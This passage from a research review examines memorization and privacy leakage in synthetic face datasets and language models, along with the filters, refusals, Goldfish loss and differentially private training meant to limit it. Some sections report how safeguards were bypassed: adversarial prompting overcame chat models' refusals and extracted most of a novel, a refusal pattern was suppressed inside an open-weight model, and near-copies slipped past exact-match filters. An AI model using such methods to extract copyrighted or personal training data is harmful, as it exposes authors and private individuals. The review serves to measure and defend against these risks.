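- Digi2Real starts from computer-rendered heads, which Microsoft built from scans of 511 consenting people.

### The first tests

Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021), in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, tested StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on FFHQ. They paired real FFHQ faces with each other and with generated faces, then scored each pair's similarity with five face recognisers. With two of the five, the generated faces scored as closer to the real ones than the real ones were to each other. With one of these two, ArcFace, at a threshold that falsely matched one real pair in 1,000, a real face was 6.6 times as likely to match a generated face as another real face. The most accurate of the five showed no clear difference.

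The team did not compare the generated faces with people outside the training set. They also used a setting that favours average-looking faces, which may resemble everyone slightly more than real faces do. The shift is therefore weak evidence that particular people's faces had leaked.

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) looked for specific people instead. For six synthetic datasets, they compared every synthetic image with every photograph used to train the generator, kept the 1,500 most similar pairs and inspected them by eye. They found convincing matches in all six. Some were near-copies, while others showed the same person in a different pose or light.

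Almost all the retrieved pairs scored above the recogniser's usual threshold, but many weren't convincing matches when people inspected them. Some showed young children, whom both people and software find hard to tell apart. Others contained no face, or two faces that observers judged to be different people. The researchers published only examples on which several observers agreed, and they gave no leakage rate. Their study shows that leakage occurs in these datasets, but its results can't be used to rank them by how much they leak.

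### Why a fixed threshold fails

In their 2026 study of nine synthetic datasets, Borsukiewicz and colleagues first tried to measure a leakage rate in the usual way. They set each recogniser's threshold so that it falsely matched 0.1% of pairs of different people in a standard test set, then counted the artificial pictures whose similarity to the closest real photograph exceeded that threshold.

SynFace's generator had trained only on FFHQ, so its pictures should have shown no leakage from CASIA-WebFace. But when the team averaged the scores of five recognisers, 100% of the pictures matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, compared with 76.9% for FFHQ. The researchers call the CASIA-WebFace matches phantom leakage.

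The number of comparisons explains much of this. A false-match rate of 0.1% applies to a single pair, but the test compares each artificial face with every photograph in a collection and keeps the best match. If the rate held for CASIA-WebFace, an entirely new face would falsely match about 494 of its 494,414 photographs. With one recogniser, the closest photographs of different real people in CASIA-WebFace also exceeded the threshold, and they were generally more alike than CemiFace's pictures were to their closest real photographs.

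Changing the recogniser can also reverse the result. For the dataset HyperFace and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the reported leakage on the same pictures was 0.3%, 57.4% and 97.4% with three different recognisers. A leakage rate from a single recogniser therefore means little.

### Scaled Overlap

The same researchers propose a measure called Scaled Overlap, which compares artificial faces with the natural resemblance between real people. It starts by finding, for each real person, the most similar other person in the collection. It then finds the most similar real person for each artificial one. The result is the average percentile of the artificial scores among the real scores:

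Scaled Overlap = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

Here f_S(x) describes how often artificial faces have a best-match similarity of x, and F_R(x) is the share of real best-match scores at or below x. The team averaged the similarity scores from five recognisers to reduce the effect of any one recogniser's errors.

Suppose a collection has four real people, whose similarities to their closest lookalikes are 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. A synthetic dataset with two people could then score as follows:

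| Best matches of the two artificial people | Share of real scores below each | Scaled Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.35 | 0% and 25% | 12.5 |
| 0.35 and 0.55 | 25% and 75% | 50 |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | 75% and 100% | 87.5 |

A score of 50 means that artificial people are as close to real people as real people are to each other. A higher score means they are closer, which is treated as evidence of leakage. One score is calculated from individual pictures and another from identities, using the average of the encodings of all of a person's pictures. Averaging reduces the effect of pose and lighting and keeps what the pictures have in common.

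To check the measure, the team mixed real photographs into HyperFace. The score rose in proportion to the share of real photographs, as it should if the measure works.

A dataset can also score below 50 on that test and still leak. HyperFace's picture-level score against WebFace4M is 14.7. If every leaked picture scored 100 and the rest stayed at 14.7, about 41% of the pictures would have to be leaked for the dataset to score 50.

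Errors in the real collection can also hide leakage. If it lists one person under two names, that person's closest "lookalike" is the same person, which inflates the baseline similarity used to judge artificial faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore suggest a limit slightly below 50.

### Four generators trained on CASIA-WebFace

Four of the nine datasets come from generators trained on CASIA-WebFace, though DCFace's also trained on FFHQ. These are their identity-level scores:

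| Dataset | Generator | Source of the identity | Score against CASIA-WebFace | Score against WebFace4M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCFace | Diffusion | Artificial face | 43.4 | 45.3 |
| CemiFace | Diffusion | Real photograph from WebFace4M | 44.4 | 93.3 |
| IDNet | GAN | Label of a real person in CASIA-WebFace | 57.1 | 44.9 |
| SFace2 | GAN | Label of a real person in CASIA-WebFace | 68.5 | 42.4 |

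Only the two GANs exceed 50 against CASIA-WebFace, although GANs copied less than diffusion models in the CIFAR-10 tests. A likely reason is that the GANs were trained with labels. Training pushes all the pictures for a label towards the photographs of one real person, which ties each artificial identity to someone real.

Other datasets in the study support this explanation. SynFace and SynMulti-PIE come from GANs trained on FFHQ without such labels, and they score 33.3 and 22.0 against it. IDiff-Face, from a diffusion model also trained on FFHQ, scores 38.8, so GANs don't always leak more identity than diffusion models. But no one has trained the same GAN with and without the labels, and the difference between IDNet and SFace2, which both use labels, is still unexplained.

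Even with the labels, few of the artificial pictures are portraits of a single real person. The ten real photographs closest to each picture usually showed six to eight different people. One person dominated the ten for 6.6% of SFace2's pictures and 5.6% of IDNet's.

DCFace and CemiFace score below 50 against CASIA-WebFace, but this doesn't rule out leakage. The five datasets whose generators never trained on this collection score between 5.1 and 20.8 against it. Some of the difference is harmless, since a generator should learn the general look of its training pictures. But the researchers also found that only generators trained on a collection produced faces as close to the people in it as the closest real lookalikes are. They consider this a sign of memorization.

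The datasets that leaked more were not better for training. In the 2025 review, recognisers trained on IDNet and SFace2 averaged about 79% on the five standard tests, compared with 89.6% for DCFace and 92.3% for CemiFace.

### Five real photographs in every CemiFace identity

CemiFace's score of 93.3 against WebFace4M is the highest in the study, although its generator never trained on that collection. *CemiFace* (Sun, Patras and colleagues, 2024) used one real WebFace4M photograph as the prompt for each of 10,000 artificial people, generated 50 pictures from each prompt, and then added five copies of the prompt itself.

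CemiFace's last step, adding copies of each prompt picture to the dataset, comes from *DCFace* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2023). DCFace's generated pictures don't always keep the same identity, so the copies give a recogniser a clearer example of the person. This raised average accuracy from 89.1% to 89.6%. DCFace's prompts are artificial faces, but CemiFace's are real, so the same step put 50,000 copies of real photographs into a dataset of 550,000 supposedly artificial pictures.

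The 2025 review noticed CemiFace's repeated pictures but treated them as a deliberate labelling choice. It compared synthetic datasets only with CASIA-WebFace, which might not contain these photographs. The 2026 study found the copies because it also searched WebFace4M.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues then removed the five copies from each identity and recalculated the scores. They report 0.89 for identities and 0.49 for pictures, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make them 89 and 49 out of 100. Arithmetic confirms this for pictures. The copies are one eleventh of the dataset, so removing them can't lower the score from 53.7 to 0.49. If the copies score 100 and the other pictures average 49, the full dataset should score (10 × 49 + 100) / 11, or 53.6, almost exactly what the team measured.

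The copies therefore explain why the picture-level score exceeded 50, but identity leakage persists without them. A generated picture may show only a faint resemblance to the prompt, but all 50 pictures share it. For an average over n pictures, the similarity to the prompt is approximately

similarity of the average = s / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

where s is the average similarity between a picture and the prompt, and r is the average similarity between two pictures of the same artificial person. Sun and colleagues measured s at about 0.285, and the 2025 review measured r at 0.296. With 50 pictures, the formula gives about 0.51, nearly twice the similarity of a typical single picture. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different recognisers, but it shows how a dataset can leak an identity when most of its pictures look unremarkable.

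Sun and colleagues set the requested similarity to zero because this produced the best training data. In a smaller trial, recognisers averaged 84.1% when the requested similarity was at its maximum and 89.6% when it was zero, probably because recognisers learn little from near-identical pictures. Even at zero, the pictures still bore some resemblance to the prompt.

### Conditioning and training data

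The 2026 study concludes from CemiFace's results that conditioning can expose identities more than training the generator does. The claim holds for this dataset, because its artificial people resemble the WebFace4M people used for prompts far more than the CASIA-WebFace people used for training.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues link the result to the identity encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers, which was itself trained on WebFace4M. The real prompts are a more convincing explanation. The study also lists WebFace4M as one source of DCFace's identity encoding, but DCFace uses artificial prompts and scores only 45.3 against that collection.

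Digi2Real supports the same conclusion. Its generator trained on 42 million photographs, including faces from the WebFace collection, yet the dataset scores only 20.4 against WebFace4M. This may be because its identities come from rendered heads, but training on so many photographs may also have left less of a trace of each person.

*Vec2Face* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator to rebuild photographs from a face recogniser's encodings. Given encodings of people it had never trained on, the generator produced recognisable pictures of them. A generator can therefore reveal a face that its weights have not memorised, because the encoding supplies the identity.

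This evidence doesn't establish that conditioning is usually the greater risk. CemiFace is one dataset with an unusually direct link to real people, and for IDNet and SFace2, the same photographs supplied both the training data and the labels. A cleaner test would use one generator with different prompts. Sun and colleagues have already made such versions of CemiFace, but they measured only how useful the pictures were for training:

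| Source of the prompts | Average recognition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real WebFace4M photographs | 91.64% |
| Faces from a diffusion model | 91.47% |
| Computer-rendered heads | 90.67% |

Replacing the real prompts with generated faces lowered performance by less than 0.2 percentage points, and replacing them with rendered heads lowered it by about one point. Calculating Scaled Overlap for all three versions would show how much of the leakage comes from the prompts. Even without that result, developers have little reason to use photographs of people who haven't consented.

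### Removing faces that look too similar

Many developers try to prevent leakage by deleting artificial faces that resemble real ones. Kim and colleagues generated 200,000 possible identities for DCFace. They removed faces with sunglasses and faces whose similarity to someone in CASIA-WebFace exceeded 0.3, which left 105,446. They then removed faces too similar to each other, which left 62,570.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel still found real people from CASIA-WebFace in the finished dataset. One likely reason is that the filter checked the prompts and not the final pictures. A second generator, trained on CASIA-WebFace, then combined each prompt with real photographs from that collection. The filter may still have helped, since DCFace has the lowest score of the four datasets against CASIA-WebFace, but there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

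CemiFace also used a threshold of 0.3, but only to keep its prompts different from one another. This prevents two artificial people from looking alike but doesn't protect the real people in the prompts.

Later projects check the finished pictures for resemblance to real people. Vec2Face's developers reported that only 0.4% of its pictures overlapped with real identities, and they removed these. The 2025 review found unusually many close matches between the released dataset and CASIA-WebFace. It lists Vec2Face as a case of possible leakage, although the people in the closest pairs appeared to be different. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) describes a successor that drops any picture whose similarity to a real training identity exceeds 0.4, and states that this ensures no leakage from the training set.

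That guarantee is too strong, because the filter relies on a recogniser, and different recognisers can give results as far apart as they did on HyperFace. The filter also checks pictures one at a time, so it can miss a resemblance that is weak in each picture but consistent across all of them. In CemiFace, about 91% of the artificial people had an average similarity below 0.4 to the real photographs they came from, so a filter with that threshold would probably have kept most of their pictures. A developer could reduce these problems by also comparing each artificial person's average encoding with those of the real people, using several recognisers.

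The 2026 study doesn't cover Vec2Face or its successor, and it doesn't compare any dataset before and after filtering, so how much these filters reduce identity leakage is still unknown.

### The risk to one person

Scaled Overlap describes a whole dataset, so it can't show whether an artificial face resembles a particular person. It also starts from the artificial people and finds the closest real ones, so it doesn't count how many real people are exposed. WebFace4M contains 205,990 people, and CemiFace used prompts from at most 10,000 of them, or about 5%. CemiFace's score of 93.3 therefore provides almost no information about the other 95%.

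A low score also doesn't guarantee every individual's privacy. A dataset of 10,000 artificial people could include one perfect likeness of a real person, which would change the identity-level score by at most 0.01.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues still recommend finding individual cases by comparing pictures directly and checking the closest matches by hand. They advise using several recognisers, because distorted, partly hidden or sharply turned faces often cause errors. *SynthProv* (Singh, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates which real photographs most influenced a given StyleGAN2 face. It combines a recogniser's score with the face's position in the generator's internal representation, so it requires access to the generator.

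All the direct comparisons also require the real photographs, and developers often don't disclose what their generators trained on. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) describes an attack that may help outsiders identify the source. The attack examines how a finished recogniser encodes faces, and can easily determine which synthetic dataset the recogniser trained on. It is less reliable at identifying the real collection behind that dataset, and it doesn't show which people in the collection have leaked.

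## Chat and image services that block copied output

Chat and image services apply safeguards to every request, unlike the filters on synthetic faces, which run once before a developer releases a dataset. A test of a service therefore measures the model and its safeguards together. The model may have memorized many passages even if the service never returns a copied one.

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from both before and after the training that turned it into a chat model, so the two versions can be compared. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a book's words that each version reproduced in runs of at least five words. The share reached 92.0% for the original version but only 10.5% to 24.5% for the chat version, and some of the chat version's matches are common phrases that match by chance. Further training brought much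 of the text back, so the chat version must still have stored it.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can refuse some prompts before the model receives them, compare the model's output with an index of known text, or train the model to decline certain requests.

For the first of these, a developer collects pairs of responses to the same request and adjusts the model's weights to make the better response more likely. The better response is a refusal when the request is to continue a novel word for word, and an answer when the request is a factual question about the novel.

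*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two others. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on five public-domain novels so that it would memorize parts of them, then gave it 200 passages to continue.

| Safeguard | Average share of the continuation copied | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | None |
| Make words from the novels less likely | 19.2–20.3% | 0–2% of outputs were badly repetitive |
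| Refuse if the model's internal activity suggests copying | 2.9% | Refused 84% of questions about events in the novels |
| Train the model to decline | 0.2% | 58% of factual answers were badly repetitive |

The safeguards that stopped the most copying also harmed legitimate answers the most. Training a second model, Mistral 7B, to decline made only 10–14% of its answers repetitive. The team used only 800 pairs of responses, so a company with far more examples might avoid much of this damage.

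A trained refusal is part of a model's weights, so open-weight models can have one too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B linked to refusing requests for copyrighted text. The model refused to give the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model agreed to write a paragraph but proposed to make one up. A refusal therefore doesn't show whether a model has memorized the text.

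### How an exact-match filter works

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter for models trained on the Pile. It works in three steps:

1. Before anyone uses the model, a program lists every run of 10 tokens that occurs at least 10 times in the training data.
2. Each time the model proposes a token, the program joins it to the nine tokens before it and looks up the resulting run.
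3. If the run is on the list, the program sets that token's probability to zero, and the model continues with a different one.

Storing the list as text would take a lot of space, so the team used a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Seven formulas convert each run into seven positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1. To look up a run, the program calculates its seven positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the run is not on the list. If all seven are 1, the run may be on the list, or other runs may have set the same bits by coincidence. The space required depends on the rate of such false alarms, f:

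bits per stored run = −ln f / (ln 2)²

The team accepted a false-positive rate of 1%, which requires about 9.6 bits per run, however long the run is. The list for the whole Pile took up 1.6 gigabytes, and 10,000 lookups took about 0.05 seconds.

The filter stopped nearly all exact copying. A GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights completed more than 12,000 test passages word for word without the filter, but only four with it. Each of those four had fewer than 10 copies in the training data, so it wasn't on the filter's list.

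### Match length and false alarms

Checking for shorter runs catches more copying but also blocks more ordinary language. Even at 10 tokens, the filter blocks "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." Checking only for longer runs lets more short copies through, and personal details are often short. A phone number usually has fewer than 10 tokens, so a model could introduce it in new words and reveal it without producing any run on the list.

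Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers for standard language tests to estimate the harm from false alarms. Of the summaries of US legislation, 88.6% contained at least one blocked run of text, often part of a law's name, compared with 18.5% of the short news summaries.

Some of these hits are false positives from the Bloom filter. If each lookup has a 1% chance of a false positive, a text with 100 runs has a 63% chance of at least one. In summaries of scientific papers, the filter blocked 1.38% of runs, so most of those hits were probably false. In summaries of legislation it blocked 3.0%, which suggests that about two thirds were real matches with stock legal phrases. The model can usually choose another word, except in fixed text such as the name of a law.

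### Filters in two products

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers an assistant called Copilot that suggests code. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added a setting in June 2022 that blocks suggestions matching at least 150 characters of public code. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares each suggestion and the surrounding code (about 150 characters) with an index of all public code on the site. Fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. Users can have Copilot discard these or show them with a link to the source.

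This index differs from the model's training data. It leaves out private code and code from other sites, and GitHub updates it only every few months. It may also leave out code that its owner deleted before the last update. If a programmer publishes a file containing customers' details and then deletes it, a model trained on the file could still reproduce the details, but the filter might no longer detect them.

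A match doesn't prove memorization either. GitHub suggests testing the feature by asking Copilot for FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise, because the usual solution will match public code. Many programmers would write almost the same lines without copying anyone.

The same company can also apply different rules in different products. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks independently, can't block matches, even if the user has chosen to block them. It highlights them in a log instead. A test could therefore find more copied code from the agent than from the ordinary assistant, even if both used the same model.

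Google has a similar filter for its Gemini models. The *Troubleshooting guide* says that a model may stop with the reason "RECITATION" if its output "may resemble certain data". Liu and colleagues encountered these stops with *The Kite Runner*, *Twilight* and other books. The messages named the book and gave the start and end of the match, so the researchers inferred that Google keeps copies of these books for the filter to use.

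Google's filter also seems to produce false alarms. In *finishReason*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a developer named Daniel reported that the filter repeatedly cut off a legal assistant built on Gemini 3 Flash. The assistant was analysing contracts, leases and police reports that its users had uploaded.

### Near-copies pass an exact-match filter

Changing one token in every 10 is enough to avoid an exact match. Ippolito and colleagues found that their models sometimes did this unprompted. When the filter blocked a token, the model might continue with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and", and then return to the memorized text. Copilot's 2022 filter also let through near-copies with changed capitals, small errors or different spacing, although GitHub said it ignored spacing.

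The researchers measured near-copies with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared words and short phrases, and counted anything above 0.75 as memorized. In models without a filter, they found up to twice as many memorized passages this way as by counting only exact copies. With the filter on, a test for exact copies would find almost no memorization, even though the model's weights were unchanged.

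A filter can also hide differences between models. Without one, larger GPT-Neo models produced text much closer to the original on average. With the filter on, average similarity stayed at about 0.6 for every size, so a researcher who tested only filtered output could have concluded that size made no difference.

Near-copies matter for privacy because a small change rarely makes a record anonymous. A home address with "St" in place of "Street" still identifies the house. A filter with looser matching would catch more near-copies, but it would also block more text that only resembles something in the training data.

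### Four chat systems and one book

For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chat models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words, asked it to continue the text exactly and, if it complied, kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

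Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the book and xAI's Grok 3 returned 70.3%, with longest near-exact passages of 9,070 and 6,337 words, respectively. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined the request. Adversarial prompting overcame these refusals and recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

The first response therefore didn't reliably show what a model had memorized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to continue a book that it had memorized almost completely. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter, so its low figure doesn't show that it had memorized little.

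An ordinary user might have received less text from Gemini. Its recitation filter interrupted the researchers' early runs. They then chose settings that avoided most interruptions and produced the most text, and only their opening request was plain.

Ahmed and colleagues caution that their results do not rank the four systems by overall risk. They used different settings for each system, and most results come from a single run. They chose most of the 13 books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, yet most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models could continue it.

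Little is known about the models that replaced these four, and no one appears to have published the same test on them. By 29 November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, and on 9 December the team's method still worked on some of the systems. Daniel's post shows that Google still used a recitation filter with Gemini 3 Flash, but it doesn't show how much that model has memorized.

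### Image services that refuse prompts about people

An image service can check a prompt for a real person's name before generating anything. This could stop the simplest kind of extraction, such as the request in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that produced a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz from her name alone. But a check against a list of celebrities would miss most private individuals. It would also miss prompts that lead to a copied photograph without naming anyone, and it would block requests for new pictures of public figures.

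In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's DALL·E models refused up to 10% of requests involving people. The researchers thought a check on prompts might be the cause.

These refusals can't explain why DALL·E 3 had the lowest similarity to the training images, at 0.6335. Assume that the average leaves out refused prompts, that the model refused a full 10% of them, and that every one would have produced a perfect copy with a similarity of 1. The average would then be

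0.9 × 0.6335 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.670

That is still below the 0.6943 for FLUX, the lowest-scoring open-weight model. The same calculation gives 0.708 for DALL·E 2, so refusals could have changed whether it scored above or below FLUX.

Refusals could have a much larger effect on a count of exact copies, because such copies are rare. Most of those that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports for Stable Diffusion are photographs of people. If a service refused the few prompts that produce them, its model could appear to have memorized no photographs.

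Strict prompt checks don't guarantee low similarity, either. Amazon's Nova Canvas rejected about 84% of plainly harmful requests in another part of the benchmark, more than any other image model. Yet the pictures it generated for the captions about people had the highest similarity to the training images. Its checks may target other kinds of content.

### Different services, similar weights

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that services can differ more than the models behind them. OpenAI's GPT-4o service reproduced an average of 7.36% of the words in 81 books, again counting runs of at least five words, and never copied more than 26 words in a row. A user would have had little reason to think the model had memorized any of the books. When the models no longer refused, the results showed that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 had memorized largely the same books, with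 a correlation of at least 0.90 between any two models' results. Google's output filter still lowered some of Gemini's scores.

Filters and refusals can therefore explain why one service returns more copied text than another, but not why one model's weights store more of it. Cooper and colleagues measured such a difference between Llama 3.1 70B and Pythia 12B on *Harry Potter* by running the models directly.

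Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the filters on prompts and outputs. Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but developers sometimes publish a version without them, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B.

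## Training methods and weight edits meant to reduce memorization

Filters don't protect open-weight models, but their developers can change the training so that the model memorizes less, or edit the weights afterwards. Apertus and VaultGemma, two language models from 2025, show how well changing the training can work at scale.

### The Goldfish loss

In ordinary training, a language model predicts every token of a passage from the tokens before it, and every error changes the weights. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed ignoring the errors on some tokens. The model still receives those tokens as context for later ones, but training never pushes it to produce them. The quantity that training reduces becomes

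loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 1 if token i counts and 0 if the program leaves it out, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

The program uses a hash to choose which tokens to leave out of the training loss. The hash is a formula that turns the preceding tokens into a number between 0 and 1, which looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. If the number is below 1/k, the program leaves out the next token, so k = 4 removes about a quarter of them. This protects repeated text because the same tokens are left out of every copy. If the choice varied, the model could learn a token left out of one copy from the next.

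Take the sentence "Send the forms to Anna Reed at 12 Mill Lane." For simplicity, treat each word as a token, let the hash depend on three words, and set k to 4. With invented hash values, the result could look like this:

| Preceding three words | Hash | Next word | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the forms | 0.62 | to | Yes |
| the forms to | 0.81 | Anna | Yes |
| forms to Anna | 0.44 | Reed | Yes |
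| to Anna Reed | 0.93 | at | Yes |
| Anna Reed at | 0.12 | 12 | No |
| Reed at 12 | 0.57 | Mill | Yes |
| at 12 Mill | 0.70 | Lane | Yes |

Every copy of this sentence has "Anna Reed at" before the house number, so the hash is always 0.12 and no copy trains the model to write "12". When the model continues the sentence, it has to guess the number, and a wrong guess makes it less likely to return to the memorized text. But a page that says "Anna Reed lives at 12 Mill Lane" has different words before the number, so the hash has a new value and there is a three in four chance that the page trains the model to write "12".

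Hans and colleagues computed the hash from the 13 preceding tokens. A shorter context could stop the model from learning ordinary phrases. For example, if the hash depended on seven words and excluded the last word of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" from the training loss, the model might never learn to finish the name.

Leaving tokens out of training protects long passages better than short ones. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of producing each memorized token and a 95% chance of guessing each token that training left out. If training left out a third of the tokens, the chance of reproducing a 256-token passage exactly falls from 77% to 1%, but the chance for a 16-token passage falls only from 98% to 75%. Personal details can be even shorter. If a phone number takes up five tokens and training leaves out a quarter of all tokens, there is a 24% chance that it leaves out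 none of the five, and then the model can memorize the whole number.

In their harshest test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the Goldfish loss at k = 4. They also trained models with 1.1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that each appeared 50 times. At k = 3 or 4, the models' continuations were hardly closer to the originals than those of a model that had never trained on the passages. At k = 4, the first error in a continuation fell on a left-out token in 81% of cases, which suggests that leaving tokens out of the loss is what prevents the model from reproducing the text.

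At k = 4, a model has to process about a third more text to learn from the same number of tokens. Hans and colleagues found no systematic loss of ability on general tests. Membership inference still worked, however. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a simple attack identified over 95% of the repeated passages after ordinary training and under 10% at k = 3 or 4, but an attack that also used each text's compressibility still identified more than 60%.

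### Apertus

Apertus is a family of language models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens with a mild form of the Goldfish loss, which left 2% of tokens out of the loss calculation and selected each one based on the 50 tokens before it.

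To test for memorization, the developers added passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of out-of-copyright books, to the training data. They included each passage between 1 and 128 times and kept others out as a baseline. They then gave the model up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. Their main score is the share of the original's tokens that also appear in the model's output in the same order, allowing gaps.

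With random sampling, the larger model averaged 0.175 on unseen passages and 0.180 on passages with 128 copies. The longest exact match grew only from about 5 tokens to about 6. Greedy decoding gave similar scores, but the model often repeated itself in loops, which lowers the score whether or not it has memorized the passage, so the random sampling results are more convincing.

The Apertus test used unseen text as its baseline instead of a matching model trained without the Goldfish loss, so it can't measure how much the method contributed. Dilution may explain part of the result, because 128 copies in 15 trillion tokens are a smaller share of the data than one copy in Hubble's smaller corpus, and Hubble's membership test barely detected single copies. But the larger Apertus model has almost nine times as many weights as Hubble's largest, and larger models tend to memorize more.

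Leaving out only 2% of tokens also does little to prevent memorization of short details. A five-token phone number has a 90% chance of losing no tokens, and even a 50-token passage has a 36% chance. The developers separately filtered personal details from the training data, which probably matters more for these details.

Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, which means the model largely reproduced them. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear on many web pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the copies. The planted versions had a line break about every 21 tokens, while web versions often break lines elsewhere. Almost any run of 50 tokens contains a line break, so the hash usually selects different tokens in the two versions. A token left out of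 one version then has a 98% chance of being included in the other, so the model can learn the whole passage from both.

Famous works also have far more copies than the planted passages, so formatting is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the same weakness could affect someone's address if it appears on several pages with different layouts. The developers of the next version remove some near-duplicate images and video before training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes discarding video frames that barely differ from neighbouring ones.

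The mild setting requires little extra compute. Making up for the missing 2% would take about 2% more text, which would add roughly 120,000 GPU-hours to the 6 million that the larger model needed. Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a language model could use the method, but it doesn't remove what a finished model has already memorized.

### How differentially private training works

The Goldfish loss comes with no guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the chance of any outcome, such as the model revealing a particular phone number:

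P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the example) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ is a small extra allowance. To meet the limit, the training program changes how it calculates each update to the weights:

1. It draws a random batch of examples and calculates the change to the weights that each example calls for.
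2. It shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit, C.
3. It adds up the changes, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the number of examples.

Suppose the limit C is 1 and three examples call for changes of size 0.5, 2 and 10. The program reduces the last two to 1. The third example might contain an unusual name and address that the model predicts badly. Reducing its change cuts its influence from 20 times that of the first example to at most twice, and the noise hides much of what remains. The noise doesn't grow with the number of examples, so it matters less in a larger batch.

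### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open-weight model to use differential privacy throughout its main training. Its guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one sequence to the training data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 7.4 times its original value, plus δ. An attacker with one guess at a random ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of being right. If the number appeared in only one training sequence, that chance could rise to at most about 8.5 in ten billion.

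In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested whether VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy, would reproduce its training data. They prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50 tokens. They detected no memorization, even when they counted near-copies, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. By the rule of three, VaultGemma's memorization rate on such passages is probably below 0.0003%.

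Training VaultGemma took a lot of computation. Each update used about 518,000 sequences, so the model processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 updates, counting repeats. That is 3.5 times as many as Apertus processed, although VaultGemma has only an eighth as many weights as the smaller Apertus model. In the announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers who use differential privacy to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without it.

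The model is also much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without this protection. These are some of the scores that Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
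| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims automatically. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. Neither comparison model matches VaultGemma perfectly. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture but has twice as many weights, and Gemma 3 1B is the same size but comes from a later generation. Still, their nearly equal scores suggest that differential privacy caused most of VaultGemma's deficit.

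In smaller experiments, Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens. A model that has not learned a fact may then state something false instead of leaving the fact out. This could be dangerous in medicine, where privacy is especially important.

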